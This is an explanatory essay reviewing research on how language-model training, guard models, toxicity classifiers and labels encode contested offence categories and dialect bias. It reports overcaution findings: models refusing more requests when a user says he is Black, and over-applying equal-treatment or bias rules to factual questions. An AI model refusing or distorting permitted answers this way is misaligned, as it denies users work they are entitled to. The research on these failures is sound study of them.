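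Classifiers can also miss hate against one group more often than against others. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four recent language models 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven different groups, and asked which sentences were hateful. One model missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other groups, and another missed them 4.4 points more often. If a developer used such a model to set rewards, training could make some insults to women more likely.

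How firmly the category holds depends on the penalty divided by β. With the same penalty, the toast would still appear about 4% of the time if β were 2, but only about 0.004% if β were 0.25. An engineer may choose β to keep training stable, without considering how it affects a disputed category.

A reward model's scores can reflect some doubt if its training data did. If it scored the toast −1 instead of −2, with β at 0.5, the toast's probability would fall to about 1.5%.

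Real training only approximates the formula, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out. The formula also treats each prompt separately, but the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change made for one prompt can affect the replies to others.

After training, the developer can delete the reward model and the chatbot will still avoid the toast, because the change is in its weights. Some developers never build a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Li and colleagues used, trains the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, so an auditor has no reward model to examine.

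### Checking replies before the user sees them

An output classifier does not change the chatbot's weights. The chatbot writes the toast, a guard model scores it, and the system withholds any reply that scores above a threshold. The category is encoded in the guard model and the threshold, and the chatbot is as likely to write the toast as before.

Some methods intervene while the chatbot is writing. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes one, reward-augmented decoding, in which a small reward model scores the most likely next words at each step and the system shifts probability towards those that should lead to harmless text. The chatbot's weights stay the same, but the reward model influences every word, so the user may get a stilted toast instead of a refusal.

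A guard model may repeat the pretraining filter's errors. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested three guard models on the sentences that the pretraining filters they studied had flagged. All three flagged sentences about transgender people more often than those about cisgender people, and sentences about women more often than those about men. LlamaGuard 3, for example, flagged 38% of the sentences about transgender people and 22% of those about cisgender people. All three also agreed to some extent with the C4 word list, although their developers had written quite different policies. A system with both a pretraining filter and a guard model could therefore learn little about a group and then block much of what it writes about that group. The test used web sentences rather than chatbot replies, so it does not show how often this happens in conversation.

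### Putting the rule in the prompt

The shallowest way to make a correction is with a written instruction, which the developer places before the conversation and can edit in minutes. It might say that affectionate use of reclaimed words within a group is acceptable. Anyone with access to the instruction can read the rule, but how the model applies it depends on what the model has already learned in training.

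Wang and Song tested how much it helps to prompt the models with a written definition that lists sex among the protected characteristics. The gap for women narrowed from 8.3 to 6.7 points in one model and from 4.4 to 2.6 in the other, but neither change was statistically significant. The models often explained a missed sentence about women as personal dislike, while describing the same words about another group as an attack on that group.

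One model already missed hateful sentences about immigrants more often than the same sentences about other groups. Adding the definition, which did not mention immigrants, widened the gap from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and the model's explanations sometimes cited the omission. The definition did little to improve detection of hate against a group it named.

Li and colleagues also found that the effect of an instruction depends on what the model has learned. They told their models to be respectful and avoid stereotypes. On one test, this barely changed the toxicity of the model trained only on C4 (31.2 before, 31.0 after), but it reduced the toxicity of the model trained with 10% 4chan text from 46.1 to 24.8.

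### How a label teaches the wrong feature

On most of these routes, a model or classifier learns the category from labelled examples, and it may learn something that merely tends to accompany the label. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 comments with the word "gay", of which 600 are abusive, and 9,000 other comments, of which 900 are abusive. A classifier that looks only for the word will estimate a 60% chance of abuse for comments that contain it and 10% for the rest. If a man writes that his gay brother is getting married, his comment gets the 60% estimate, even if every label in the training set is correct. This is called a spurious correlation, because the word predicts the label in the data but isn't what makes a comment abusive.

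In this example the correlation comes from sampling, because people direct a lot of abuse at gay people. It can also come from the labels themselves, when raters misread an unfamiliar dialect as rude. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes both problems. It cites 2019 research in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African-American English offensive, and another study that found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five datasets. It also cites a 2022 study in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic.

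The two causes need different remedies. A developer can reduce a sampling problem by adding harmless comments that mention gay people. If raters have mislabelled a dialect, more examples labelled the same way will make the problem worse.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, showed how these errors could pass from labels into a corrected model. They applied four methods to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019:

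- further training on harmless comments
- PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes
- GeDi, which combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained to steer away from toxic text
- an output filter, which generates ten continuations and keeps the least toxic

The labels came from a public set of online comments. Xu and colleagues left out comments that 10% to 50% of raters had called toxic, which kept many disputed cases out of training.

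They measured the damage by perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text harder to predict. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Uncorrected GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. With GeDi at the strongest setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high.

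The corrected models were less toxic, but people who compared the models' writing also found that their continuations were worse when the prompt was in African-American English, and that they were especially likely to change the subject. The output filter had no effect on perplexity, because it leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, but it did affect which text the readers saw.

The ratio of 400 is an extreme result. GeDi's default setting produced almost infinite perplexity, so Xu and colleagues used a setting a hundred times weaker for their main comparison. Some of the damage came from training on comments and testing on tweets, but that alone would not explain why the damage was so much greater for some groups' language. The gap also widened under stronger correction with every method whose perplexity they measured.

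### Whether the problem persists

GPT-2 is now very old, and developers have since changed their models and methods. Recent studies have mostly tested the parts of a correction, such as reward models and filters, rather than repeating the comparison of a model before and after correction.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on conversations automatically translated into African-American English. On average, the models picked the reply marked as better in the original data 4 percentage points less often than they did in the untranslated conversations. All 17 gave higher scores to the untranslated replies, even when the user's prompt was in African-American English. A chatbot trained on such scores would tend to answer these users in the English associated with white Americans.

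The translation may have caused part of this, because it can produce unnatural sentences. On text people had written themselves, some reward models scored African-American English higher and others did not. Answering in a different dialect is also not obviously a harm. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African-American English found a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The drop in accuracy is harder to defend. For example, when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, one reward model scored a refusal higher, but when the question was in African-American English, it scored giving out the number higher.

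Newer reward models still have biases. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested one such model by changing only the race or gender mentioned in the prompt. The model scored the same reply higher when the prompt described a white or male person.

Some of these biases appear to have shrunk where developers paid attention to them. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 reward models for stereotypes. On race, seven models preferred the stereotyped answer and seven preferred the opposite. The seven that preferred the opposite also ranked highest on a standard benchmark. On gender, 12 models preferred the stereotyped answer and none preferred the opposite. The study suggests that current preference data reduces stereotypes about race and religion but not about gender and occupation.

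Dialect still affects some safety filters for image generators. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found that one filter, PromptGuard, censored 44% of harmless prompts in African-American English, 23 percentage points more than in standard American English. Adding a comparable number of typing errors to standard English didn't have the same effect, so the filter was reacting to the dialect and not just to unusual spelling. But another safety method censored under 1% of the harmless prompts in African-American English, and Indian English made almost no difference.

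Correction can also reduce a gap between dialects. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) compared the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B with one whose safeguards had been removed. Both gave simpler explanations to people who wrote in African-American English, but the difference was larger without the safeguards. This narrow measure provides little evidence about offence categories, but the result is a reason not to blame every dialect gap on correction.

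Wang and Song provide the best evidence that one of the old errors, treating the mention of a group as a sign of hate, has faded. Their four models usually recognise the uncontroversial point that a sentence can mention a gay or Black person without being abusive. One model wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless sentences about Black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group, but 8 of its 13 mistakes involved reclaimed slurs, which the test includes only for some groups. When Wang and Song compared identical sentences, the excess fell to 3.6 points, and most of the other gaps in false alarms disappeared. The models have more trouble with reclaimed slurs, so they might still flag the man's toast.

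## How corrected models treat cases the audit never covered

After the developer trains the chatbot to avoid replies like the toast, people will send it requests that no auditor examined. The correction may make the chatbot apply the category too broadly and refuse a novelist who needs the slur for a line of dialogue. It may suppress only the form of harm the auditor looked for, so the chatbot avoids the slur but still gives gay characters demeaning roles. Or it may improve replies about gay people but worsen replies about another group.

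Most experiments on this question deal with stereotypes and unequal treatment, and few deal with slurs. Only some compare the same model before and after a correction, while the others compare two different products or test only finished models.

### A stereotype before and after post-training

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3 70B, one with only pretraining and one that had also gone through post-training. Both versions share the same pretraining corpus, so differences between them come from post-training.

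Sun and colleagues wrote 9,232 prompts of two kinds. Explicit prompts asked how strongly the model agreed with a statement, for example that "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Implicit prompts gave the model the same sort of words and asked it to pair them. The words covered good and bad traits, guilt and innocence, and weapons and harmless objects. The two kinds of prompt were matched for length, word order and content, so they differed mainly in how directly they raised the stereotype.

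| Prompt | Biased answers before post-training | Biased answers after | An unbiased model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% | 0% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% | 50% |

An auditor would conclude that post-training had almost removed the stereotype if they used only the explicit prompts, but that it had made the stereotype much worse if they used the implicit ones.

"Black" and "white" name colours as well as races, which seems to explain much of the difference. When the researchers replaced the words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model gave biased pairings 38.5% of the time, which is below chance. When they added a prefix showing that the words meant colours, the figure was 93.6%, about the same as for the words alone. So the model behaved as if the words on their own meant colours.

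Sun and colleagues looked for the same pattern inside a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. At each layer, the model represents each word as a list of numbers called activations. The researchers copied the activations for "black" and "white" from a word-pairing prompt into a new question, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. They measured how much this raised the probability of the answer "color" and subtracted the change in the probability of "race". A positive score means the activations carried more information about colour than about race.

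In the post-trained model, the words alone scored 0.188, almost the same as words labelled as colours (0.189) and far from names (−0.345). In the pretrained model, the words alone scored −0.022, close to an even balance. Post-training apparently made the model less likely to represent an ambiguous "black" as a race.

To test whether this caused the biased pairings, the researchers took activations from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them while the post-trained 8B model was doing the pairing task. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the ambiguous words as races reduced them further, to 42.4%. It also reduced explicit bias, although some versions of the fine-tuned model failed to give a clear answer about 17% of the time.

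Sun and colleagues think the model's safeguards operate only when it recognises that a prompt is about race. If post-training makes it recognise race less often, the safeguards operate less often too. On this account, the correction weakened the racial category in ambiguous contexts but entrenched the form of the test, because the model had learned to reject direct statements linking a race to something bad.

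This account has some problems. If the model processes "black" as a colour, pairing it with "revolver" may have nothing to do with Black people, because many revolvers are black. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging how a user might take the answer, but an association that meets it is weaker evidence that the model has learned a racial stereotype, especially as the bias disappeared when the test used names.

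The activation experiments also used a model that did not show the pattern they were meant to explain. The post-trained 8B model still gave biased answers to 61.1% of explicit prompts, so its safeguards often failed even when the subject was obvious.

The before-and-after comparison is strong, but it measures the effect of post-training as a whole, which also teaches a model to follow instructions. A pretrained model that often misunderstands the task will answer almost at random. Part of the rise from 64.1% to 91.4% may therefore come from the model answering more consistently.

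### Prejudice against a dialect

Suppression is easier to see when a text suggests a person's race without naming it. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues adapted a method linguists use to study attitudes to accents. They put a tweet in African-American English or standard American English into a sentence such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and compared the probabilities the models gave to different adjectives. In one version, the two tweets had the same meaning. The researchers also asked the models about African Americans directly.

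They used both tests on GPT-3 and its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They scored how favourable the models' top adjectives were on a scale from −2 to 2. For African Americans as a named group, the average rose from −0.22 to 1.05, as adjectives like "brilliant" and "passionate" replaced ones like "aggressive" and "lazy". For people who wrote in the dialect, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that was not statistically significant. The top adjectives for this group were "dirty" and "ignorant" in the older model, and "lazy" and "aggressive" in the newer one.

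The prejudice also affected decisions. Hofmann and colleagues gave the models hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a statement by the defendant. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7% when the statement was in African-American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to hide racism on the surface. Their comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 is suggestive evidence, but the two products may differ in more than human feedback. The comparison also used few combinations of prompts and settings, so it could have missed a moderate improvement in the scores for the dialect.

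Both models are now very old, but the prejudice has also turned up in newer ones. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten models whose weights are public, using 260 sentences in four varieties of English. They measured which adjectives each model associated with the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten associated more negative adjectives with African-American English and Nigerian Pidgin than with standard American English, and the adjectives for Pidgin were the most negative overall.

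Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige than Pidgin, did better than standard American English when the writer was a prospective tenant, but worse in the more personal settings. So the models did not simply mark down any English that differed from the American standard. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, and the two native speakers who checked them may have missed some artificial features.

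Some of the ten models were only pretrained, and others were also instruction-tuned. The prejudice can therefore arise without post-training, and ordinary post-training does not reliably remove it. Human feedback might even reinforce it, since Mire and colleagues found that reward models often score standard English higher.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that post-training does not always hide prejudice when the subject is explicit. The researchers asked three post-trained models to rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated each tweet alone, two of them were less biased if the prompt named the dialect, much as Hofmann and colleagues would expect. When they rated two dialect versions of a tweet side by side, naming the dialects increased the bias in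 two of the three.

However, Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans, while Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect. A model could learn to speak well of African Americans and still give low marks to a text labelled as African-American English, particularly if nobody checked for that during training.

Comparing tweets side by side also increased the bias when the prompt did not name the dialects. In one model, DeepSeek-V3, the average difference between dialects grew by about half. This matters for audits because an auditor may well score each text separately, while an employer who uses a model to rank job applicants has it compare them.

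Kondapally and colleagues then tried a correction by training Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in African-American English the score it had already given the standard version. Every training example was a single tweet. When the model rated single tweets afterwards, the gap between dialects narrowed for about half of the traits, although the paper is inconsistent about which ones. In side-by-side comparisons, some gaps narrowed and others widened. This before-and-after test suggests that a correction's effect can depend on whether a question takes the form used in training, even when the tweets and traits are the same.

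### Treating groups alike when they differ

A model can also over-extend a sensible rule. A model trained not to treat social groups differently may ignore differences that matter.

The best-known example of over-extension is from February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazis. If an image generator draws nearly every doctor as a white man, a developer can correct this by making it vary the people it draws. Google had probably made a correction like this, which then applied present-day demographic categories to a historical scene and made the images inaccurate. The images don't show whether the cause was training, an instruction added to the prompt or something else.

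*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) treats the Gemini images as one example of a wider failure to separate fair distinctions from prejudice. In other examples from the paper, Anthropic's chatbot Claude said that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women, and Gemini recommended the English actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China.

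Wang and colleagues measured the problem with eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of the questions, the right answer distinguishes between two groups. For example, a synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. In the other half, the right answer treats the groups alike.

Each model received two scores. "Difference awareness" is the share of questions in the first half that the model answers correctly. "Contextual awareness" falls when the model distinguishes between groups in the second half, where it should not. Suppose a model gets 600 of the first 1,000 questions right and wrongly distinguishes between groups in 200 of the other 1,000. Its difference awareness is 600 ÷ 1,000, or 60%, and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ (600 + 200), or 75%. Random guessing would score about 33% on each.

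Two of the ten models Wang and colleagues tested, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B, scored at least 95% on existing fairness tests but rarely more than 75% on the new ones. The older tests may be part of the problem, because 32 of the 37 they reviewed treated any difference between groups as a fault. If a developer corrects a model until it passes such tests, the results won't show whether it has stopped making legitimate distinctions.

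The researchers also added instructions telling three of the larger models to avoid bias. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. For example, a model might correctly answer that women were over-represented in an occupation and then, when told to be fair, answer that neither sex was. One instruction said it was illegal to consider any protected characteristic, so a model that followed it was bound to do badly. The results are still useful because they compare the same model with and without a correction, and they show how easily a written rule about fairness can change a model's answers to questions of fact.

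Some of the questions depend on disputed values. One asks whether there should be a greater effort to increase the representation of Black Americans, white Americans or neither among management analysts. The answer marked correct is Black Americans. Someone who opposes affirmative action would choose "neither", and so might a federal agency applying the executive order on "woke AI". Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may hold different values and advise them to choose the question sets that suit their purpose. An auditor who uses all eight sets to check for over-extension would add another contested category to the audit.

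Newer models have a similar weakness. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four sets of value-based questions. After Luna answered, they asked it to answer again, using three different follow-up prompts. Its average difference awareness on the affirmative-action questions dropped from 76.8% to 24.8%. All three follow-ups lowered its scores on every set, including one that only repeated the question, so some of the drop must come from being asked twice. A model may take a repeated question as a hint that its first answer was wrong.

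Zhang and colleagues argue that models can recognise relevant differences between groups, but default to equal treatment when they have to spot a difference and decide what to do about it in one step. The researchers separated the steps by first asking the model whether group membership mattered, then asking for its answer. This produced the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

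The improvement is less impressive when the questions that call for equal treatment are included. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy on the whole affirmative-action set fell from 60.4% to 51.9%. The two-step method had mostly replaced one blanket rule with another, with the model answering that group membership mattered in 96.7% of questions when it should have done so in half.

Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, found the same tendency when they asked Llama 3 8B whether a correct answer required recognising a difference between groups. The model answered yes for 88.6% of the prompts, but yes was correct for only 50.2%. The paper describes safety-tuned models as blind to identity, but this result suggests the opposite. Both findings may hold if a model readily treats any mention of a group as important, yet still gives the equal-treatment answer when it has to choose between the groups.

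A mention of identity can also make a model more cautious. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected more than 24,000 responses from two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to prompts drawn from Wikipedia. The models refused more often when the user said he was Black, while using features of African-American English in the request did not increase refusals. The user's race did not affect whether the request was safe, so these extra refusals look like over-extension.

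Wang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Haq and Saldías all tested post-trained models without comparing them with their pretrained versions. Their results show that these models apply equal treatment or caution too widely, but are much weaker evidence that a correction caused this.

### When a correction moves the harm

Developers who correct one stereotype in a model usually check whether that stereotype has weakened. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) also examined the effect on other stereotypes. The researchers applied four correction methods to ten fairly small models, with 1 to 7 billion weights. Each correction targeted one category of stereotype (gender, race, religion or profession), and the researchers then measured all four. This gave 160 corrections and 640 measurements, 480 of them for untargeted stereotypes.

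Two of the methods found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to an attribute such as gender, and subtracted it at one layer or five as the model processed text. Another method edited a small part of the model's weights, and the last added an instruction to the prompt.

The measurements came from StereoSet, the test whose loose definition of a stereotype Wallach and colleagues criticised. Each item begins with a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and offers a stereotyped continuation, one that contradicts the stereotype, and one that is irrelevant. Coherence is the percentage of items for which the model prefers at least one of the meaningful continuations to the irrelevant one. The stereotype score is the percentage for which it prefers the stereotyped continuation to the contradictory one, so 50 means no overall preference. The test combines them as

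combined score = coherence × min(*s*, 100 − *s*) ÷ 50

where *s* is the stereotype score. A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40 ÷ 50, or 72.

The combined score for the targeted stereotype improved significantly in only 20.6% of corrections. The score worsened significantly in 31.5% of the measurements of other stereotypes. For example, corrections for race lowered the score for professions by an average of 3.2 points.

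These figures exaggerate how often one stereotype replaced another, because the combined score also falls when a model becomes less coherent. If the model in the example kept its stereotype score of 60 but its coherence dropped to 80, its combined score would fall from 72 to 64. Seven of the ten models became less coherent on average. Xu and colleagues found similar general damage in GPT-2, where correction made some groups' language much harder for the model to predict.

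Chand and colleagues also found some real displacement. On the stereotype score alone, many corrections reduced the targeted stereotype but strengthened others. They suggest that models represent race, religion, gender and profession in overlapping ways, so changing one disturbs the rest. Among the untargeted stereotypes, religion had both the largest improvements and the largest deteriorations, but the test has only 78 items about religion, so a few changed answers could shift the score considerably.

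The comparison isolates the effect of the corrections because each model served as its own baseline, but it covers only quick repairs on small models. Chand and colleagues did not test reward-based training, which changes a model much more broadly and could cause either more displacement or less.

Correcting a model's answers can also move harm into its explanations. Pan and colleagues tried to correct Llama 3 8B, whose answers almost always treated group differences as relevant. They gave a larger model the right answers, had it write a short explanation for each, and trained the smaller model on these answers and explanations. Accuracy on new questions rose from 39.0% to 68.2%, partly because the model stopped hedging or refusing to answer.

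But on 435 of the 1,624 test questions, the retrained model's explanation was more harmful than the original's. One of the paper's examples asks whether a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education. The original model wrongly said no, but its explanation, that hiring should depend on qualifications, was harmless. The retrained model correctly said yes, but added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding. An auditor who recorded only the yes or no would have counted this as an improvement.

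Most of the 435 cases were less blatant. In about two-thirds, the judge rated the change as severe, typically because the new explanation no longer pointed out a harmful assumption. The judge was another language model, though its verdicts agreed fairly well with people's on a sample of 200.

Pan and colleagues then trained the model again on safer explanations for the cases they had found, and the number fell from 435 to 119. These cases came from the same 1,624 questions they used to measure the improvement. The drop shows that the model's explanations improved on the audited questions, but it gives little evidence about its explanations elsewhere.

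## How one auditor's categories reach other models and later audits

An auditor's mistakes can spread when many developers rely on the same tool both to make corrections and to check them. For offensive language, that tool has often been Perspective API, which scores how toxic a text is. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 and made it free to use. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

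Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. But datasets, filtered corpora and trained models will still contain Perspective's judgements about what is toxic. Perspective is also the best-documented case for the third test of entrenchment, which is whether later checks miss a category's errors.

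### A definition and the labels underneath it

Jigsaw's public definition of a toxic comment is one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotators who labelled the training data could call a comment toxic if it met only one of these two conditions. An annotator who found the birthday toast rude could label it toxic even if they were sure no guest would leave.

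The link between rudeness and leaving is also doubtful. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. The same post can drive some readers away and keep others, so its effect depends on the reader as well as the text.

Perspective's scores are easy to misread too. Jigsaw adjusted them using a set of comments that was half toxic and half not, unlike most real collections of text. Suppose a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of toxicity in that balanced set, or odds of 7 to 3. In a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for the same comment fall to 7 to 57, or about an 11% chance. A researcher who removes every comment scoring above 0.7 from that forum might think most of the removed comments are toxic when most are harmless.

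### One tool that labels, filters and grades

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. In 29 of them, researchers used it to filter training data for language models, and in 61 they used it to evaluate language models. The rest tested Perspective, criticised it or used it to study online discussion. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's engineering manager, Lucy Vasserman, named Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that had evaluated their models with Perspective.

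Researchers also used Perspective's scores as training labels. They trained models on these labels, and then used Perspective, or a benchmark that Perspective had labelled, to grade the results. An invented example shows how this can reward a mistake. Suppose a chatbot's 1,000 replies include 100 insults and 50 affectionate uses of reclaimed slurs. A toxicity classifier flags 80 of the insults and 40 of the affectionate replies. One developer trains the chatbot to avoid whatever the classifier flags. Another asks the people concerned and trains it to avoid only the insults. If both succeed completely, the results are:

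| Chatbot | Insults left | Affectionate uses left | Replies the classifier flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 100 | 50 | 120 |
| Trained on the classifier's labels | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Trained on people's labels | 0 | 50 | 40 |

The last chatbot is better in both respects, but an auditor who uses the classifier will rank it below the other corrected one. The auditor will also miss the 20 remaining insults, because the classifier never detected them.

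Hartmann and colleagues do not show how often Perspective was used to both filter and grade the same model, because they assigned each paper a single type of use. Their survey does show that Perspective was common at both ends of a model's development. They call their work a position paper and say their claims about the loop rest on qualitative evidence and the literature search.

They also warn that Perspective's faults are unusually visible because Jigsaw was open about them. Jigsaw reported that Perspective rated harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic, and it ran a public competition on the problem. Vasserman told Tech Brew that Jigsaw had added harmless examples of words like "gay" and "Muslim" to Perspective's training data. Outsiders know much less about closed tools, whose faults may be worse.

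### When the measure itself changed

Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without always telling its users. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used benchmark of about 100,000 sentences. Researchers give a model the start of each sentence and use Perspective to score what the model writes next.

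The benchmark originally had 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's scale. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, more than two years later, 48,600 fell in the lowest quarter and about 5,200 in the highest. The number of prompts that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues report this as a 49% drop, but the counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

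They also rescored text from the 37 models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that had been running for about six months. HELM had kept its old scores for older models while adding new models, so it was comparing models measured in different ways. On the main toxicity measure, 13 models' results changed, which altered the rank of 24. An OpenAI model called text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its text was the same. The least toxic models hardly moved.

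These changes could be evidence against entrenchment, since Jigsaw could evidently revise what its tool treated as toxic. Some revisions were probably improvements, because slurs change and earlier versions had known biases. But a dataset labelled in 2020 kept its 2020 labels, and any model trained on it still reflected them. Perspective also had no public version numbers, so a developer whose model scored better than last year's couldn't tell whether the model had improved or the measure had become more lenient.

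After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to use it to score new text or repeat an old measurement. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which they collected between May and August 2026, so researchers can keep studying the tool's errors. They advise using the scores only for historical comparison, because the release preserves a single version of a category that used to change.

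### Categories that outlive a tool

Jigsaw won't help users move to another service, but it mentions tools "inspired by Perspective's capabilities". The most widely used open alternative is Detoxify. Its developers trained it on the datasets from Jigsaw's public competitions, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. According to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Someone who switches from Perspective to Detoxify gets a model they can inspect and keep, but it would probably score the toast no better.

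Developers can also copy the categories without the labels. *S-Eval* (2024) is a safety test with a taxonomy of 8 broad types of risk and 102 specific ones. The Chinese technology company Alibaba adopted a 28-category version of this taxonomy for its guard model *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026). The developers explain that creating their own standard might have introduced new biases and inconsistencies. That is a sensible reason, and outsiders can criticise one public list more easily than a dozen private ones.

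A borrowed list of categories carries contested judgements with it. One of the 28 categories, "social disruption", includes incitement to "illegal assemblies". Calling for a particular protest might be a crime in one country and a protected right in another, but a developer who uses the guard model's default settings applies the category in both.

*ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) also takes its taxonomy from S-Eval. Both guard models list "abusive curses" as a form of hate speech, but they describe hate speech differently. ConsisGuard's description covers language aimed at people because of characteristics such as race, religion or gender, while YuFeng-XGuard's covers insulting language used to attack anyone, so it would include calling a colleague an idiot. The shared name would hide this difference from an auditor comparing the two models' hate speech totals. The two models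 are also weak evidence of how widely S-Eval has spread, because Alibaba researchers worked on both.

Neither definition seems to cover the toast, which attacks nobody. But YuFeng-XGuard's prompt gives only the names of its standard categories, so the model has to learn their meanings from labelled examples. One language model wrote the labels and a more capable one checked them. Some of the new labels changed an example from "safe" to "unsafe" or the reverse. The developers removed some of these examples, by their estimate about 10% of the data, to make the training more consistent. Many had probably just been mislabelled, but contested cases are also likely to receive contradictory labels, so the guard model may have seen fewer of them.

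The developers used S-Eval's data as a main part of YuFeng-XGuard's training, then tested the model on S-Eval and other benchmarks. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed harms and false alarms, was 91.1 out of 100 on S-Eval's chatbot responses, compared with 54.6 for LlamaGuard 3. Part of this gap may exist because YuFeng-XGuard had learned S-Eval's categories and LlamaGuard 3 had not. But familiarity does not fully explain its good results. Across ten benchmarks of user prompts, its average is still the highest if S-Eval is left out.

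YuFeng-XGuard also has a smaller version, which its developers trained to imitate the full model. The smaller version therefore inherited the full model's categories, but it did not get the extra training in following new policies that was meant to make those categories adjustable.

### Labels written by models

Language models now write many of the labels that people used to. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects classifiers for anti-immigrant hostility in German TikTok comments. The category is contested because annotators must separate hostility to immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. They trained some classifiers on 3,800 labels from people and others on about 25,000 labels from either GPT-5.2 or the open model Qwen3.5, then compared all the classifiers with the majority view of human annotators.

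Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels beat those trained on human labels in three of four comparisons, at about a tenth of the cost. Anyone who objects to model-written labels has to take this result seriously.

The choice of model affected which opinions got flagged. On comments about welfare and economic competition, GPT-5.2 found hostility about as often as people did, while Qwen3.5 found it 16 percentage points more often. Both flagged far too many comments about border control, by 49 and 55 points, but there were too few of these to affect the overall results much. A developer who trained a classifier on Qwen3.5's labels could unintentionally suppress more complaints about welfare.

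The wording of the question also affected the results. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for a single verdict, it flagged welfare comments 29 points more often than people did. The gap almost disappeared when they asked first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and then whether it portrayed them negatively. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) likewise found that small changes in wording affected the hate speech labels that 17 language models gave to Bangla text.

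Model-written labels also made the classifiers' mistakes harder to find. Classifiers trained on human labels were more than 90% confident in 2% to 14% of their errors. That share was 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. Moderation systems often send only uncertain cases to human reviewers, who would therefore see fewer of these errors. The machine-labelled training sets were more than six times as large as the human-labelled ones, which may account for some of the extra confidence.

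People who recheck inherited labels often disagree with them. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators reversed 27.5% of the labels they checked in WildGuardMix, a safety dataset that other developers use for training and testing. They changed slightly more labels from safe to harmful than from harmful to safe, so the original labels were not simply too strict.

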